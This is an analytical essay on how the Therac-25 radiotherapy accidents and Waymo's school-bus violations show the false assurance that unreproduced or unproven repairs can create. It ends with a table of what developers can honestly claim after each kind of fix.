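Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and weigh them more heavily against other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo therefore combined an attempted fix with another mitigation, since slowing down reduces the danger even if the car remains unsure.

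### The Therac-25 and the switch repair

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine with no learned parts. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter then evened out and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous strength. The previous model had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

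On 26 July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator entered the command to proceed, as operators routinely did, and it stopped again. After the fifth pause, it shut down. A technician found nothing wrong, and six more patients received treatment that day without incident. AECL later estimated that the first patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

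AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly, so they wired that error into a machine. This showed that an error in one switch could give the computer an ambiguous position, and that the turntable's locking pin could engage when the turntable was well out of place. The engineers changed the design to tolerate one faulty switch and had the software check that the turntable was moving properly.

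AECL had re-created a supposed cause, and the weaknesses this exposed made the switch theory look better supported than it was. AECL had shown that a switch error could confuse the machine, but not that one had done so in Hamilton. It told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". *The Therac-25 Incidents* lists the belief, without adequate evidence, that AECL had found the cause among the serious mistakes that led to the later accidents.

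AECL wrote to hospitals with much more confidence, claiming that the new design had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. At best, that figure could describe only the danger from faulty switches. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors, yet it gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy.

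In the announcement, AECL also told users to return to normal procedures, now that the new switches and software were in place. After the accident about three months earlier, it had asked them to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment. Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had asked for an independent device to verify the position, but AECL did not install one at that time.

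### How the hospital in Yakima used the claim

A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modifications in September 1985. In December, a patient there developed a striped red burn on her hip after a treatment. The staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They asked AECL, which replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

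The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had installed additional safety devices. He quoted the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude and said that because of it "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". This is direct evidence that announcing a repair made people less likely to recognise the next failure.

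The hospital staff were confident partly because of the switch repair and partly because AECL had told the hospital that there were no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton. An honest answer might have led the staff to doubt the repair. No one can say how much of their mistake came from the safety figure and how much from AECL's false answer.

The hospital could not have learned much from its own experience either. The eleven machines had six known accidents in 20 months, or about one per machine every three years. If accidents were equally likely at any time, there would be about a 40% chance that all eleven machines would run for three months without one, even if the repair had done nothing.

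### Reproducing the failure in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered too little radiation, but the patient had received a huge overdose. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April, and on 11 April it gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

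AECL repaired nothing in Tyler between the two accidents. The hospital was falsely reassured because engineers had tried to make the machine fail and could not. Waiting to patch a system until someone reproduces its failure is therefore no protection if people keep using the system as before.

After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the failure depended on how fast she corrected her entry. An AECL engineer who tried it the next day could not produce the error until Hager told him to type quickly.

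The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software stopped checking for changes early in that period. If an operator corrected the treatment type in the remaining seconds, the turntable moved to the new position but the beam kept settings for the old one. If the engineers had always typed slowly, they could have extended their first day of testing to weeks without reproducing the failure.

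Reproducing the failure made it possible to measure the overdose, find the fault and repair the code. It also helped a physicist in Chicago, who looked for the same bug in the older Therac-20 and eventually connected it with fuses that had been blowing for years, mostly when new students used the machine. Nobody had been hurt, because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, a mitigation that worked even though nobody knew about the fault.

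### A second fault after a successful reproduction

Even a very good reproduction may reveal only one of several faults. On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because a different software error allowed the beam to come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose.

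AECL's engineers could not reproduce this accident at first, but they examined the software and found a flaw that explained it. Knowing the exact typing speed that triggered the failure in Tyler would not have helped them. After Tyler, AECL had told hospitals, as a temporary measure, to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts, but this would not have prevented the accident either. Checking the turntable by eye, which AECL had stopped requiring in 1985, probably would have.

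The broader changes planned after Tyler would also have prevented this accident, according to an AECL manager quoted by Leveson and Turner, but AECL had not yet installed them. They included a circuit that would detect a dangerous pulse of radiation and shut off the beam independently of the software. Leveson and Turner explain that the circuit protected against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. AECL and the FDA had spent months exchanging revised plans before the accident. This delay is good evidence for installing broad mitigations first, even after someone has reproduced a failure.

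The Therac-25 accidents support the argument about false assurance, but they don't prove that better attempts to reproduce the Hamilton failure would have saved lives. An FDA official thought in 1987 that the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner consider a software error likely but say nobody can determine which one. If engineers had found the error in 1985, they might have prevented the 1987 death and still missed the Tyler bug.

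### Waymo's cars and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after one incident in Atlanta. It judged that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

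Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while children were still getting on or off.

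Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and developed a software update. After what the company calls "successful validation", it installed the update across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but no further repair followed because every car already had the November update.

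In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had them yet. Later failures are hard to interpret when a company announces a repair before installing it everywhere.

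The violations continued after the installation was complete. In early December, the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) quotes the district's transport director as saying that "another two or three violations" followed the tests. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total. Education Week (2026) gives 23 at around the same time, so the exact total is uncertain.

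Five more violations in about eight weeks was slower than before, but those weeks included holidays. If school was in session for five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer would occur 24% of the time even with no improvement. The count is also compatible with a patch that halved the rate.

### Several possible causes

Waymo's explanation may cover only some of the violations, because it concerns cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that many cars in the videos did not visibly stop or slow. The district's transport director also said that some had not stopped before reaching the bus. These cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and changing how a car judges whether it is blocking traffic would not necessarily correct that.

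Some of the violations could have had a different cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it had identified, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, though some of those may not have led to citations that Waymo knew about. Education Week also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025 but does not give their dates. Any that occurred before the August release would need another explanation.

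One later incident had another cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

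The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. If an engineer replayed the log with the recorded answer, the car would pass the bus again. Replaying it with the answer changed to "Yes" would show whether the car would have stayed where it was. Neither replay would show why the agent was wrong. To find that out, Waymo would have to examine what the agent saw, how the question appeared and how much time the agent had to answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

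Public records on the recall do not show whether Waymo reproduced the original failure before installing the update. The company said it had identified the behaviour and validated the change, but did not disclose whether the old software failed the validation tests. Waymo might have replayed the September and October logs and seen the old version drive on and the new one stay still. That would have been excellent evidence that the update repaired that fault, and the later violations could have come from other faults. The case therefore shows that the update did not end the violations, but it cannot prove that a failure to reproduce the fault was the reason.

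### The request to stop at certain hours

The Austin district had asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This mitigation did not depend on any theory of the cause, and it would have prevented the 12 January incident whether the car, the agent or both had made the mistake. Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA on 24 November, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during those hours.

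Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its November update sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. In January, after violations had continued, it spoke of "material improvement" since the update.

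A suspension would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Passengers who travelled with human drivers instead might have faced a higher risk of some kinds of accident. But a good average safety record does not show that a car is safe in a situation where it keeps making the same mistake.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its cars' operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. He suggests measures short of a full suspension, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as one that is loading children. Avoiding the stops would help whether a car fails to detect a bus's signals or recognises the bus and drives on anyway, but treating every stopped bus as loading would help only in the first case.

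Koopman also compares the 24 violations with about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and estimates that only about 1% of human drivers there pass school buses illegally. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure. Waymo could calculate this rate from its logs and publish it, which would help others judge the claim that its cars do better than people.

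False assurance lasts longer when only the company that made a repair can check whether it worked. Waymo relied on its update when it refused to suspend service, but the district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, kept counting violations and found that they continued. The hospital in Yakima, however, had no independent record of the dose and depended on the manufacturer's opinion.

### The recall query of November 2026

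On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the update was adequate and why incidents continued. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

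A query does not establish that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Most of the violations Austin had counted by mid-January came before the update was complete, so the majority that NHTSA says came after the fix must include incidents outside Austin's count.

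The update could also have helped a lot even though most incidents happened after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. If the later period included 30 weeks of school, a 70% cut in weekly incidents would still have left slightly more incidents after the update than before. A growing fleet or closer monitoring could also have raised the later total. The majority does show that incidents continued in significant numbers relative to those before the update, but measuring how much the update helped requires comparing rates.

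Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, also reports this claim, but Bot Mutiny could not check it. If correct, it is much better evidence than the company had in December. If Austin had no violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, the rule of three would put the rate there below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025.

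That calculation treats citations as a complete count of violations. The cameras on Austin's buses make this more plausible there than in other cities, but a car can break the law without receiving a citation. The absence of citations also would not show that the November update worked, since violations continued into January. Later software, better remote assistance or different routes could explain it instead. Waymo can reasonably claim an improvement on this evidence, but it would need to compare the versions under similar conditions to say which change produced it.

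### What a developer can truthfully claim

A developer's claim should depend on what the patch does and how the developer tested it.

| What the developer did | What the developer can say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped using the system in dangerous conditions | The system no longer operates at these times or in these places | The cause, and whether the failure can happen elsewhere |
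| Added and tested an independent limit or shutdown | The system stops when it reaches this limit, whatever the cause | Whether it can do harm without reaching the limit |
| Repaired a suspected cause without reproducing the failure | We removed a weakness that could have contributed | Whether the weakness caused the failure |
| Repaired code after reproducing the failure | The old version fails this test and the new one passes | Whether other faults can produce the same failure |
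| Retrained a model and compared failure rates | The rate fell by this much in these tests, with this margin of error | The rate in real use, and whether other behaviour became worse |
| Saw no failures in service after a patch | We saw none in this many uses and would have noticed them | Whether the patch was the reason |

For learned systems, the claim that retraining fixed a failure is the easiest to overstate, even when researchers have reproduced the failure many times. KataGo learned to resist the original attack but still had the underlying weakness. Anthropic measured lower rates of harm in its newer models, but in simulations rather than real use.

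Developers also need to decide what evidence would justify lifting a precaution. After Hamilton, AECL could have written that it had strengthened the switches, could not reproduce the accident and did not know whether a switch had caused it. Hospitals would then have had a good reason to keep checking the turntable by eye until an independent device could do so. In Austin, Waymo and the district could have agreed that the cars would return to normal hours only after a set number of recorded encounters with stopped buses without a violation. Waymo would have needed about 3,000 encounters, all without a violation, to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below one in 1,000. It could have collected many of these with safety drivers in the cars, ready to brake if the software started to pass a bus.
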